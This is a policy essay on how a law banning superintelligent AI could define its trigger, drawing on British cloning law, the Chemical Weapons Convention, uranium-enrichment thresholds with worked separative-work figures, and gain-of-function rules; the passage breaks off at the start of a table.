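# Where frontier AI ends and superintelligence begins: the search for a legal trigger for a ban

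## What a ban on superintelligence would have to define

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. It remains hypothetical, but several leading AI companies say they aim to build it, and a movement to ban it has formed in response. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills to ban it in the United States and the United Kingdom. Frontier AI is already on sale. The term covers the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so the models it covers change every few months.

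A ban on superintelligence has to distinguish it from frontier AI, which is difficult because developers pursue both with largely the same chips, data, staff and methods. Companies also expect each new frontier model to be more capable than the last. Inspectors could not enforce the ban by closing a separate superintelligence facility, because none exists. Legislators therefore need a trigger, a fact whose proof brings the prohibition into force. Developers also have to be able to recognise that fact in advance, since a company cannot obey a ban unless it can tell, before it starts, which training run would be a crime.

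American courts treat advance notice of what a law forbids as a matter of basic fairness. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to apply a law about vehicles to an aircraft, and held that "so far as possible the line should be clear". In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), it said that a person of ordinary intelligence must have fair notice that the conduct he contemplates is forbidden. In *Bouie v. City of Columbia* (1964), it sided with people convicted for staying at a lunch counter, because the state's courts had broadened the statute after the event. So legislators who pass a vague AI ban cannot count on judges to clarify it later and apply it to a developer who has already acted.

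### What the word covers

Most later definitions of superintelligence resemble the one in Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. The definition leaves the hardware open, so a superintelligence could be one computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things no individual can, but he argued that they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". This exclusion is now awkward for legislators, because a thousand copies of one model working on a shared project are organised like a company but built like Bostrom's networked computers. A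 statute would have to specify whether its test applies to the single model or the whole group.

The best-known call for a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be built "safely and controllably", and strong public buy-in. Tens of thousands of people had signed it by the end of 2025. The statement's introductory lines describe AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026), instead describes AI capable of outperforming all humans "at most cognitive tasks".

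The difference between the statement's definition and the press release's hardly matters in a petition, but it would matter a great deal in a criminal statute. A system that beats every living person at 60 tasks in 100 and fails at the other 40 meets the press release's definition but falls well short of the statement's. The press release also omits the word "significantly", so a narrow margin would be enough. Neither version lists the tasks, so nobody can count a majority. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, instead refers to AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". The American bill, as summarised in The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, covers AI that surpasses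 humans across most fields or that could destroy or disempower humanity.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who signed the statement, predicts in the same press release that frontier systems could surpass most individuals across most cognitive tasks within a few years. The institute's definition of superintelligence differs from his description only in replacing "most individuals" with "all humans".

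The statement sets conditions for lifting the prohibition but does not define what would trigger it. Its signatories disagree about what kind of measure they have endorsed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, calls it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, calls it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". On Russell's reading, the proposal resembles the approval of new medicines, where the maker has to show safety first. Officials would need a trigger on either reading to know which projects must stop or wait for approval and which may continue.

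### Where in the making of a model a law could attach

Automated training, not a programmer, sets the hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers, called weights, that determine an AI model's behaviour. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can say with certainty from the weights why a model made a particular choice or how it would act in unfamiliar circumstances. An inspector therefore has to examine what went into the model or watch what it does.

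Work on a model starts with pre-training. The developer runs an enormous amount of text and other data through the model, which predicts each next piece, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. This takes thousands of specialised chips and lasts weeks or months. The natural measure of this stage is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Before the run begins, the developer can estimate this figure fairly well, because it has to reserve the chips, but it does not yet know how capable the model will be. European and Californian lawmakers already attach duties to compute thresholds.

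After pre-training, the developer trains the model further on selected examples and often rewards it for correct answers or finished tasks. This post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant or an agent that can carry out long pieces of work. The developer can repeat it many times, and another company can post-train a model that it did not pre-train. A legislator who sets a limit on compute therefore has to decide whether post-training counts towards the total and, if so, which company's total.

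Testing comes next. The developer or an outside evaluator gives the model tasks and records how it does. This is the earliest stage at which anyone has good direct evidence of what the finished model can do, but by then staff can use it and thieves can copy it. The model is then deployed, usually inside the company first and to paying customers later. Most product law applies at the point of sale. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, finds this pattern in the European Union's AI Act. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI at about human level across the board.) The Act's prohibitions cover marketing and use, so on the lawyer's reading a company may still build a prohibited system internally. That may be good enough for a manipulative app, but it is a poor fit for a technology whose critics fear what it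 might do before anyone sells it.

Ability can also grow after training. The same weights do more when the user connects them to a web browser, a programming environment or other copies of the model, or pays for more running time on each problem. A model could test below a capability limit and exceed it six months later without any change to its weights. Partly for this reason, some proposals cover both the training and the running of models. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes a ban on training above a compute limit. In case someone has already created a catastrophically dangerous system, it also proposes monitoring the chips that run finished models. Inspectors would either look for forbidden kinds of work or verify that the chips run only approved models. Scher and colleagues would also restrict some research, because better algorithms yield more ability from the same compute.

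If a ban applies early in a model's development, officials can still prevent the model from existing, but they have to act on an estimate of what it will be. If they wait for evidence, a company may already have built the model they wanted to prevent.

Legislators must also choose what a ban should target. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) sorts existing prohibitions by whether they target a capability (what a system can do, whatever its use), a use (an application, whatever the system's abilities) or an outcome (a specified harmful result). A cap on compute does not fit neatly into any of these categories because it targets an input. An outcome is the weakest of these targets for a ban on superintelligence. The lawyer on LessWrong objects that if a law prohibits whatever leads to human extinction, nobody can establish that the trigger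 has been met until the people who would enforce the law are dead. Prohibiting whatever *could* lead to extinction would let officials act earlier, but the ban would then depend on a prediction that experts disagree about.

### Rules, standards and the errors of each

Legal theorists distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is a rule, and "drive carefully" is a standard. Kaplow (1992) argued in *Rules Versus Standards* that the difference is one of timing, because lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas a court decides what a standard requires afterwards, when it judges what somebody did. Someone has to study roads and accidents before settling on 100, so rules typically take more work to make. A standard leaves that work to every driver who wonders what "carefully" requires and to every court that has to decide. Kaplow added that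 where people can easily work out how a rule applies to what they are about to do, their conduct is more likely to reflect it than to reflect a standard whose meaning is settled later.

On cost alone, the case for a rule set in advance is weaker for frontier AI than for roads. Millions of people drive every day, so setting a speed limit costs little per driver, whereas only a few companies train frontier models and officials could afford to study each project. The problem with a standard is that courts work out what it means after the fact. Convicting a careless driver comes too late to help the victim, but it still warns other drivers. If the supporters of a ban are right about the danger, a court that first decides what "superintelligence" means after somebody has built one may be too late to protect anyone.

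Legislators do not have to choose a single number as the trigger for a ban. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separates how precise a law is from when its content is decided. A law can be crude and fixed in advance, or detailed and worked out only in court. Licensing roughly combines a loose test with useful timing, because an official rules on each project before it starts.

One drawback of rules is that they often rely on a measurable stand-in for their real concern. A speed limit is meant to prevent dangerous driving, but the police cannot measure danger, so they measure speed. Lawyers call such a rule over-inclusive because it catches a driver doing 110 on an empty, dry motorway, who endangers hardly anyone, and under-inclusive because it misses one doing 90 in thick fog, who may kill somebody. Any rule of this kind will have both faults unless the stand-in matches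 the real concern perfectly. Moving the limit reduces one fault but worsens the other. A second limit for fog would reduce both, but it would make the rule longer and lead to disputes about what counts as fog. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI for what tomorrow’s AI might do* (2026), an opinion piece in Reason, argues that the American bill is over-inclusive, since its sponsors themselves describe today's models as having traits that the bill would forbid.

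### Two tests for a trigger

A trigger for a superintelligence ban has to be both administrable and danger-tracking. It is administrable if officials can apply it before the harm occurs, which means that an outsider can check it in time and at bearable cost, and that developers find it hard to evade. It is danger-tracking if it catches the dangerous cases and spares the harmless ones. Each of these tests has parts that one can check separately, and the two driving laws show how much the results can differ.

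| Test | Part | Speed limit | "Drive carefully" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrable | Measurable before the act | Yes: the driver has a speedometer | Partly: the driver must guess at a court's view |
| Administrable | Verifiable by outsiders | Yes, by radar | With difficulty, often after a crash |
| Administrable | Hard to evade | Fairly: drivers slow down near cameras | Harder to game, easier to argue about |
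| Administrable | Fair notice | Strong: a sign by the road | Weak in borderline cases |
| Danger-tracking | Dangerous cases missed | Slow driving in fog | Few, if courts judge well |
| Danger-tracking | Harmless cases caught | Fast driving on an empty road | Few, if courts judge well |

Evasion is a greater concern with AI companies than with drivers, because the companies have large legal departments and a lot of money at stake. The LessWrong post compares them with multinationals that push tax avoidance right up to the legal limit of evasion, and concludes that a ban needs precise thresholds with strong penalties, like nuclear rules that specify kilograms of plutonium. The comparison partly undercuts this conclusion, because tax codes are full of precise thresholds, and tax advisers use them to arrange clients' affairs just below the limit. Precision helps with fair notice and verification,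 but whether it also helps against evasion depends on how easily a developer can stay under the threshold and still get the forbidden result.

The two errors under danger-tracking, allowing dangerous AI and banning safe AI, are not equally serious, and people disagree about how to weigh them. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable, so they would set limits low and accept the loss of useful AI. Someone who thinks the danger is remote will focus mostly on the lost medicines and products. Many disputes about where to put the line are about how to weigh these two errors.

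### Natural lines and workable lines

Sceptics of a ban can correctly point out that machine ability comes in degrees. Computers have beaten people at particular tasks for decades, as TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes, and regulators would have to decide when improvement across a broad enough range of tasks becomes unacceptable. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on legal personality, doubts that lawmakers can easily define "likeness to a human mind" in computational terms. The absence of a natural line, meaning a boundary that exists in the technology whether or not a law marks it, would not by itself rule out a workable law. Legislators might still be able to use a drawn line, which they set at some point on a continuous quantity.

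The age of majority shows that the second claim does not follow from the first. People become mature enough to sign contracts gradually and at different ages, and countries have set the age of majority differently. Japan kept it at 20 until 2022, and England at 21 until 1970. Yet hardly anyone concludes that the law cannot tell children from adults. In criminal law too, the US Supreme Court held in *United States v. Petrillo* (1947) that the possibility of "marginal cases" is not sufficient reason to find an offence too ambiguous.

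A natural line between frontier AI and superintelligence would be of little use to a legislator if the developer could recognise it only after crossing it. The clearest candidate for such a line, if it exists, is the point at which AI systems begin to improve their successors without human help, and progress then feeds on itself.

None of this proves that a workable line exists for superintelligence. The age of majority works because the state records birthdays, nobody can change theirs to gain an advantage, and the errors are tolerable, since a mature seventeen-year-old loses only a few months. But an AI developer chooses how much compute to use and how to prepare for a test, and a single missed case could be the one the ban was meant to prevent. Age is also a stable guide to maturity, since an eighteen-year-old in 2035 will probably be about as mature as one today. Scher and colleagues,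 however, expect models trained at their proposed limit to become more capable, potentially much more, by the time such a treaty could take effect.

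## Human cloning and nerve agents: bans whose object can be named

Britain has made it a crime to implant a cloned human embryo, and nearly every country has joined the treaty that bans chemical weapons. Both bans needed careful drafting, even though clones and nerve agents are distinct things with names. Britain's first attempt to define the embryos it wanted to control failed in the High Court. A ban on superintelligence would have a less obvious line to follow, because superintelligence would be much more of something that frontier AI already has.

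### Two definitions that missed Dolly

The cloning technique at issue is somatic cell nuclear transfer, which British ministers usually called cell nuclear replacement. A scientist takes an unfertilised egg and replaces its nucleus, which holds nearly all of its DNA, with the nucleus of an ordinary body cell. An electrical or chemical stimulus can then start the egg dividing as though a sperm had fertilised it. The resulting embryo has almost the same genes as whoever supplied the body cell. Scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep this way in 1996.

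Parliament had tried to outlaw human cloning six years earlier. Under the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, nobody could create or keep an embryo outside the body without a licence, and no licence could authorise replacing the nucleus of "a cell of an embryo". Progress Educational Trust's *Never mind the law on cloning* explains that the drafters meant this clause to stop cloning, but the later technique puts the new nucleus into an egg, which is not an embryo. The Act's general definition of an embryo covered "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete", but nuclear transfer involves no fertilisation.

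Bruno Quintavalle, acting for the ProLife Alliance, an anti-abortion group, asked the High Court to rule that cloned embryos therefore fell outside the Act. The government relied on legal advice that a court would look to the Act's purpose, which was to regulate the creation and use of embryos. On 15 November 2001 Mr Justice Crane read the Act literally and ruled for Quintavalle. Lord Hunt, a health minister, told the House of Lords that anyone could now create an embryo by nuclear transfer, for research or to make a baby, without regulation under the Act (Hansard, 2001). Britain's ban on cloned babies had consisted of the regulator's refusal to license them, and the regulator no longer had authority over cloned embryos.

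### An offence that does not mention cloning

Parliament closed the gap in 19 days. The *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* made it an offence, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman a human embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation". The word "cloning" appears in the Act's title but not in the offence. Lord Hunt told peers this was because such terms mean different things to different people in a fast-moving science, and because the government wanted to stop the implantation of anything other than an embryo made from sperm and egg. A court had to establish only how the embryo was created, without deciding what a clone is or how closely two genomes match.

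The offence did not closely match the ordinary meaning of "cloning". A doctor can also clone an embryo by splitting it in two, which is how identical twins arise in nature. The new offence did not apply to the copies if the original embryo came from sperm and egg. Lord Hunt answered that such embryos remained under the 1990 Act and that the regulator had said it would not license splitting for treatment. Control of this kind of cloning therefore depended on the regulator's power to refuse a licence.

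Baroness Knight, who wanted Parliament to ban the creation of cloned embryos altogether, listed other gaps. In her view, the bill would not stop anyone from putting a cloned embryo into an animal or an artificial womb, and it might not cover an embryo made by fusing a human cell with an animal's egg. It also left "embryo" undefined. Some of what she objected to was deliberate, because the government wanted to make it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman while letting licensed research on such embryos continue.

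This worked because implantation is a discrete act required for any cloned birth, at least until somebody builds an artificial womb. A law against cloned children loses very little by prohibiting implantation rather than an earlier step, since an embryo in a dish cannot grow into a child. People who objected to creating the embryo itself, as Knight did, got almost nothing from the Act. The right step to prohibit depended on which harm Parliament meant to prevent.

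### How the courts rescued the 1990 Act

The government's appeal succeeded in January 2002. *Purposive Interpretation and the Regulation of Technology* (Adcock and Beyleveld, 2007) compares the three rulings. The Court of Appeal read extra words into the definition, so that fertilisation had to be complete only "if it is produced by fertilisation". The House of Lords reached the same result in March 2003 for a different reason. Lord Bingham held that the words about fertilisation specified when the law should start treating something as an embryo, and that the Act's object was live human embryos outside the body, however they came about. The digest of *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle* also records Lord Steyn's principle that courts should generally treat a statute as "always speaking", so that they can apply it to present-day conditions.

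Bingham's argument depended partly on the claim that Parliament in 1990 did not know an embryo could arise without fertilisation. Progress Educational Trust's *Shoddy judgement from law lords* disputes this. The 1984 Warnock Report, which led to the Act, had already discussed making embryos by nuclear replacement, so on this view Parliament knew of the alternative and chose to define embryos by fertilisation. If so, the judges overrode Parliament's choice while thinking they were filling a gap. I find it hard to see why Parliament would have wanted cloned embryos to go unregulated, but the criticism weakens the historical part of Bingham's reasoning.

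The episode is only limited reassurance for anyone drafting an AI ban. Progress Educational Trust's *Interpreting the House of Lords decision on cloning* treats the ruling as a precedent for cases in which science has overtaken a statute, and British judges may well be willing to interpret a law this way again. But the appeals took 16 months, and they concerned a regulator's remit, so nobody was facing prison. A developer on trial could raise the fair-notice objection that succeeded in *McBoyle*, the American aircraft case.

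The new reading of the definition also left other parts of the 1990 Act relying on the outdated assumption that embryos are made by mixing gametes (eggs and sperm). The Act limited how long a laboratory could keep an embryo, counting from "the day when the gametes are mixed", but no gametes are mixed in nuclear transfer. Adcock and Beyleveld conclude that the Act set no time limit for cloned embryos, although a separate bar on keeping any embryo past a certain stage of development arguably still applied. The consent rules had the same problem because they referred to the people who provide gametes.

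Parliament rewrote these provisions in the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008*, which also repealed the 2001 Act. According to the official notes to the 2008 Act, the law now applies to all live human embryos "regardless of the manner of their creation". The time limit runs from the start of the process that creates the embryo. Ministers can extend the definition of an embryo by regulation as science develops, but not to include anything containing non-human DNA. The Act has a separate five-part definition for mixed human and animal embryos, which had worried Knight.

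The ban on implantation also changed form. The Act now defines what a clinic may implant, a "permitted embryo", instead of naming what is forbidden. The embryo must come from a permitted egg and permitted sperm, with its DNA unaltered and no cells added. Implanting anything else is unlawful, including the products of techniques not yet invented. Ministers can make exceptions to prevent serious mitochondrial disease, and did so in 2015.

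### The 14-day limit

The same legislation bars British laboratories from growing a human embryo for more than 14 days, with a penalty of up to ten years in prison. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025) describes development as gradual on both sides of that line. The embryo is a compact cluster of cells, then a hollow ball, and begins to attach to the womb at about day six or seven. Around day 14, a groove called the primitive streak appears, and the cells start to arrange themselves into the three layers from which the organs grow.

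The 14-day limit falls close to a visible event, the appearance of the primitive streak, and the law uses both. Under the statute's current text, headed *Activities governed by the Act*, a laboratory must stop when the streak appears. The streak is treated as having appeared by the end of day 14, not counting time in the freezer, even if nobody has seen it. Progress Educational Trust's *Should we extend the 14 day period for cultivating human embryos* jokes that a lawyer can answer a client's question about day 15 with "No". An inspector who cannot judge the state of an embryo can still check the date in a laboratory's records.

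For a long time the 14-day limit did not constrain scientists, because embryos survived in the laboratory for five or six days at most. In 2016 two research groups reported keeping them alive for 12 or 13 days, and pressure to extend the limit followed. The International Society for Stem Cell Research removed culture beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited activities in 2021, according to Origo's *Brit tudósok lazítani akarnak az embrió kíséltetekre vonatkozó törvényen* (2023). The same article describes a British consultation in which most of the 70 participants, after 15 hours of discussion, supported extending or changing the rule in some way, provided that regulation stayed firm. Britain's regulator, the HFEA, has since recommended a longer limit.

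Scientists can also study later stages without keeping an embryo that long, by growing structures from stem cells that resemble parts of an embryo at 18 to 21 days. These structures generally lack other parts, such as the region where the brain develops. Britain had no specific legal framework for such models when the Nuffield Council reported in November 2025. As the models improve, somebody will have to decide when one counts as an embryo, the same question that arose in Quintavalle.

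The rule is still a drafting success. The Nuffield Council's reviews found no study that had kept embryos alive past 14 days, even in countries that might allow it. This is weaker evidence of compliance than it seems, because keeping embryos alive that long remains difficult. But the record does show that a legislature can set a numerical limit on a continuous process and have people treat it as binding for 35 years.

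### Poisons that began as pesticides

Nerve agents look like a better candidate for a natural line, since sarin is a particular molecule that a laboratory can identify. They disable an enzyme that clears a chemical signal from the junction between nerve and muscle. The muscles cannot relax, and victims usually die because they cannot breathe. Organophosphate insecticides, which are chemically related to nerve agents, disable the same enzyme in insects.

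Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company IG Farben, was looking for insecticides when he made tabun, the first nerve agent, in 1936. In Britain in the 1950s, Imperial Chemical Industries sold a pesticide called Amiton, then withdrew it because it was too poisonous to use safely. Military scientists took an interest in the compound and its relatives, and the V-series of nerve agents, including VX, came from this family. Amiton was both a farm product and a weapon, so chemistry did not separate the two categories. An acceptable insecticide differed from a weapon partly in how small a dose would kill a person.

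The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, could not define what it bans by chemistry alone. Article II, in the text published by the OPCW, the body that oversees the treaty, starts with broad definitions. A toxic chemical is any chemical whose action on life processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm, whatever its origin or method of production. A precursor is any reactant that takes part at any stage in making one. Chlorine and many medicines meet the first definition, and a ban on everything that meets either would shut down the chemical industry.

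An exception, which lawyers call the general purpose criterion, keeps the ban from covering the ordinary chemical industry. Toxic chemicals and their precursors are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". The exception applies only as long as their types and quantities fit those purposes, which include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. The same substance can therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on its use. Police may use tear gas on rioters, for instance, but the treaty forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare.

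Because of the condition on types and quantities, the purpose test does not depend on what a factory's owners say. If a company claims to make pesticide but holds a chemical that no pesticide maker needs, or far more of an ingredient than its sales would require, inspectors have evidence against the claim.

### What the lists are for

The Convention also has three schedules, which list chemicals that Article II describes as "identified for the application of verification measures". The schedules determine what governments declare and where inspectors look, but they do not define the ban. A chemical's schedule depends largely on how much peaceful use it has.

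| Schedule | Peaceful use | Examples | Main quantity limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or none | Sarin, VX | A country may hold one tonne in total, for permitted purposes |
| 2 | Some, on a modest scale | Amiton | Plants declare from 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical |
| 3 | Large-scale industry | Phosgene, used in making plastics | Plants declare above 30 tonnes a year |

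The Chemical Weapons Convention uses numerical cut-offs throughout. The entry for sarin and its relatives stops at side chains of ten carbon atoms, although the molecules' properties don't change abruptly at the eleventh. Article II's definition of a chemical weapons production facility excludes plants with a capacity below one tonne. It also excludes a plant where the chemical is an unavoidable by-product making up no more than 3 per cent of the output, if the plant is open to inspection.

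The Novichok nerve agents showed why the ban needs to be separate from the schedules. Soviet chemists had developed them in secret, and the schedules did not name them when attackers used one against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury in 2018. The treaty's members voted to add them to Schedule 1 in November 2019, the first change to the schedules. Using a Novichok as a weapon was already illegal, because the general purpose criterion covers any toxic chemical. If the ban had covered only the scheduled chemicals, a chemist could have escaped it by inventing a new one.

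A good definition can do little more than settle what a ban covers, and it did not make Syria obey the Chemical Weapons Convention. International investigators held the Syrian government responsible for a sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun in 2017, four years after Syria had joined the treaty. No one seriously argued that sarin fell outside the ban, so Syria and its allies disputed the facts instead.

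### What an AI ban could borrow

The cloning ban forbade a discrete act, the implantation of a cloned embryo. AI development also has discrete acts, such as starting a large training run or releasing a model, and an inspector could establish that either had happened, but neither corresponds to implantation. Companies start large training runs to make ordinary products, so starting one does not distinguish a dangerous project. Release comes near the end of the process, but a finished model can be dangerous before it is released, whereas a cloned embryo threatens nobody before it is implanted.

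The larger difference is lawful demand. Hardly anyone needs a cloned child, and sarin has no use in farming. The Convention even builds this into a definition: a plant can count as a weapons facility if it makes an unlisted chemical that is usable in weapons and has no peaceful use above one tonne a year. Superintelligence would not meet any test of that kind, because its developers expect it to do better what paying customers already want from frontier models. Uranium enrichment is a closer match on this point, because reactors and bombs need the same material at different concentrations.

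A purpose test works better for chemical weapons than it would for superintelligence. Chemical weapons usually cause harm because someone means to cause it, so a pesticide maker with honest intentions is mostly safe to leave alone. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence fear that well-meaning developers would lose control of what they had built. Every company could truthfully declare a peaceful purpose without reducing that danger. Checking quantities would not help much either, since a company selling frontier AI has a commercial reason to own enormous numbers of chips.

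The permitted-embryo approach is more promising. A legislature could list the kinds of AI system that companies may build and forbid the rest, without having to define superintelligence. However, Parliament could rely on a stable description of the ordinary embryo, based on sperm and egg, while ordinary AI systems keep changing. A list based on today's models would soon forbid the next generation of commercial products along with anything more dangerous.

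The separation of a broad prohibition from the facts that officials check does carry over to AI. The 1990 Act tied its definition to one way of making an embryo, and scientists found another. An AI statute that defined its object by today's training methods would risk the same problem. The 2008 Act and the Convention both define their objects without regard to method, give officials something narrower to look for, and provide for updating the details. The chemical schedules were first amended after 22 years, but a list of AI triggers would probably need revising every year or two, and whoever had the power to revise it would decide much of what the ban meant.

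## Enriched uranium and gain-of-function research: lines drawn across a continuum

Uranium enrichment and research on dangerous pathogens resemble AI development more closely than cloning or nerve agents do, because in both fields useful and dangerous work fall on the same scale. Governments have still drawn lines in both. For uranium, they chose a numerical threshold that inspectors can check by measurement. For pathogens, US officials have been trying since 2012 to describe the experimental results they fear, and have rewritten the description several times.

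Reactors and uranium bombs both depend on uranium-235, an isotope whose atoms split easily. It makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium, and enrichment raises that share. Most power reactors use fuel at 3 to 5%, while weapon designers want about 90%, and the same type of centrifuge can produce both. The legal line falls at 20%. The American definition, in PolicyRisk's *Title 22, §6324*, is typical in classifying uranium at 20% or more as "highly enriched".

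### How much of the work comes before 20%

Most of the work of enriching uranium to 90% is done by the time it reaches 20%, even though 20% is less than a quarter of 90%. If a plant starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium and keeps all 7 that are uranium-235, it has to remove 825 of the other atoms to reach 4%, another 140 to reach 20%, and only 27 more to get close to 90%.

Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). They use a value function, V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x)), where x is the fraction of uranium-235. A plant splits its feed into an enriched product and a depleted remainder, called tails. With the subscripts p, f and t for product, feed and tails, one kilogram of product requires

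F = (x_p − x_t)/(x_f − x_t) kilograms of feed, and

V(x_p) + (F − 1)V(x_t) − F·V(x_f) units of work.

With natural uranium feed at 0.711%, tails at 0.25% and product at 90%, F is about 194.7 and the work is 1.758 + 193.7 × 5.959 − 194.7 × 4.869, or about 208 SWU.

Suppose the plant stops at 4% and later continues with the same tails. It needs 23.9 kilograms of the 4% material for each kilogram at 90%. Each of those 23.9 kilograms took 5.83 SWU to make, so the plant had already done about 140 of the 208 SWU when it stopped. The same calculation for other levels gives the following figures.

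| Uranium-235 | Where it occurs | Kilograms needed for 1 kg at 90% | Share of the work already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% | Natural uranium | 195 | 0% |
| 4% | Power reactor fuel | 23.9 | 67% |
| 20% | Legal start of "highly enriched" | 4.5 | 91% |
| 60% | Iran's most enriched stock | 1.5 | 98% |
| 90% | Weapons | 1 | 100% |

A plant large enough to fuel one big power reactor does roughly 100,000 SWU a year. In theory, it could turn natural uranium into 90% enriched material containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in three weeks. Starting from uranium already enriched to 20%, it would need two days. Operators would take longer in practice because they would have to rearrange the centrifuges, but the civilian industry clearly has far more capacity than a bomb requires.

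### Why the line works anyway

The 25-kilogram figure comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. The agency calls it a "significant quantity", meaning roughly the amount of material at which it can no longer rule out a nuclear explosive. The agency's table, which appears in a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission document, lists 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium and 75 kilograms for uranium enriched below 20%. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) quotes a passage that traces these values to the agency's first safeguards glossary in 1980.

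The threefold jump at 20% does not correspond to any jump in the physics. One significant quantity is 125 kilograms of uranium at 20% enrichment, but about 377 kilograms at 19.9%. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* considers a stock of about that size. Further enrichment would turn it into some 80 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, or nearly three significant quantities by the stricter count. The same paper repeats an argument that the IAEA should cut its values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight, which would reduce the latter from 25 kilograms to about three.

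These criticisms of the numbers are serious, but they would matter more if the numbers defined the offence. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most countries to make nuclear weapons and sets no ceiling on enrichment. The significant quantities help the agency decide what its inspections should be able to detect, which is much the same purpose that the schedules serve in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The IAEA (2001) describes its glossary as having "no legal status". The lawyer on LessWrong who proposed nuclear thresholds as a model for an AI ban was therefore thinking of the wrong part of the system.

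The numbers are good enough for that job. Enrichment is one physical quantity, and two laboratories that analyse the same sample should get the same answer, whichever machine enriched it. Governments declare their sites and stocks, so inspectors have a figure to check. The 20% line also leaves a margin, since a country that crosses it still has to enrich further and build a device. The calculation above shows that this margin is small when measured in work, so it is useful mainly because inspectors who visit often can notice the next step before the country finishes it.

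### Iran's stockpile

Iran has tested how much the line depends on those visits. In 2015 it agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and from 2021 Iran enriched uranium to 60%. Inspectors were still visiting Iranian facilities almost daily until Israel and the United States attacked the sites in June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. By then, inspectors had counted 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%.

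That stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, estimates that the stock could supply as many as ten bombs, though he adds that this does not mean Iran has a bomb (Castanet, *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*). Enriching all of it to 90% would require about 1,400 SWU, which the single-reactor plant described above could supply in five days.

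The agency has been unable to verify the stockpile since the attacks. In a report of 13 November 2026, Grossi wrote that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" and could not conclude that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. The agency also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran had declared at Isfahan. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. The agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026, fifteen months after the inspections stopped.

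Nobody disputes what 60% enrichment means, so the definition did not cause these problems. Foreign governments knew for four years that Iran had gone well past the 20% line, but despite this warning they could not agree on a response that kept inspectors in the country. Iran now refuses access, citing the threat of further attacks. Military action has twice followed the agency's findings, so other governments may also come to see inspections as a risk.

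### Defining research by its expected result

Virologists sometimes alter a pathogen to learn what would make it more dangerous. In research published in 2012, they created strains of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets. Such work may help health officials recognise a threatening strain in nature, but a laboratory accident could release one. This work became known as gain-of-function research, a poor name for a legal category because geneticists use "gain of function" for any mutation that gives an organism a new ability. Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning dangerous gain of function*, found the phrase in the titles or abstracts of about 20,100 papers. Only 145 appeared to concern dangerous work, and 59 of those were reviews or commentaries.

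An ethical analysis from 2016, *Gain-of-Function Research*, describes experiments intended or expected to make a pathogen more transmissible or virulent, or perhaps those that actually do. A legislator would have to choose whether a rule should depend on the scientist's intent, the expected result or the actual result. A rule based on actual results applies only once the new pathogen exists. US officials have relied mostly on expected results, which lets them intervene beforehand but requires someone to make a forecast. Godbold and colleagues set out most of the definitions in the table below, which also includes the 2014 funding pause.

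| Year | Measure | Pathogens covered | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Oversight of "dual use" research | 15 listed pathogens and toxins | Any of seven outcomes, such as greater harm or a wider range of hosts |
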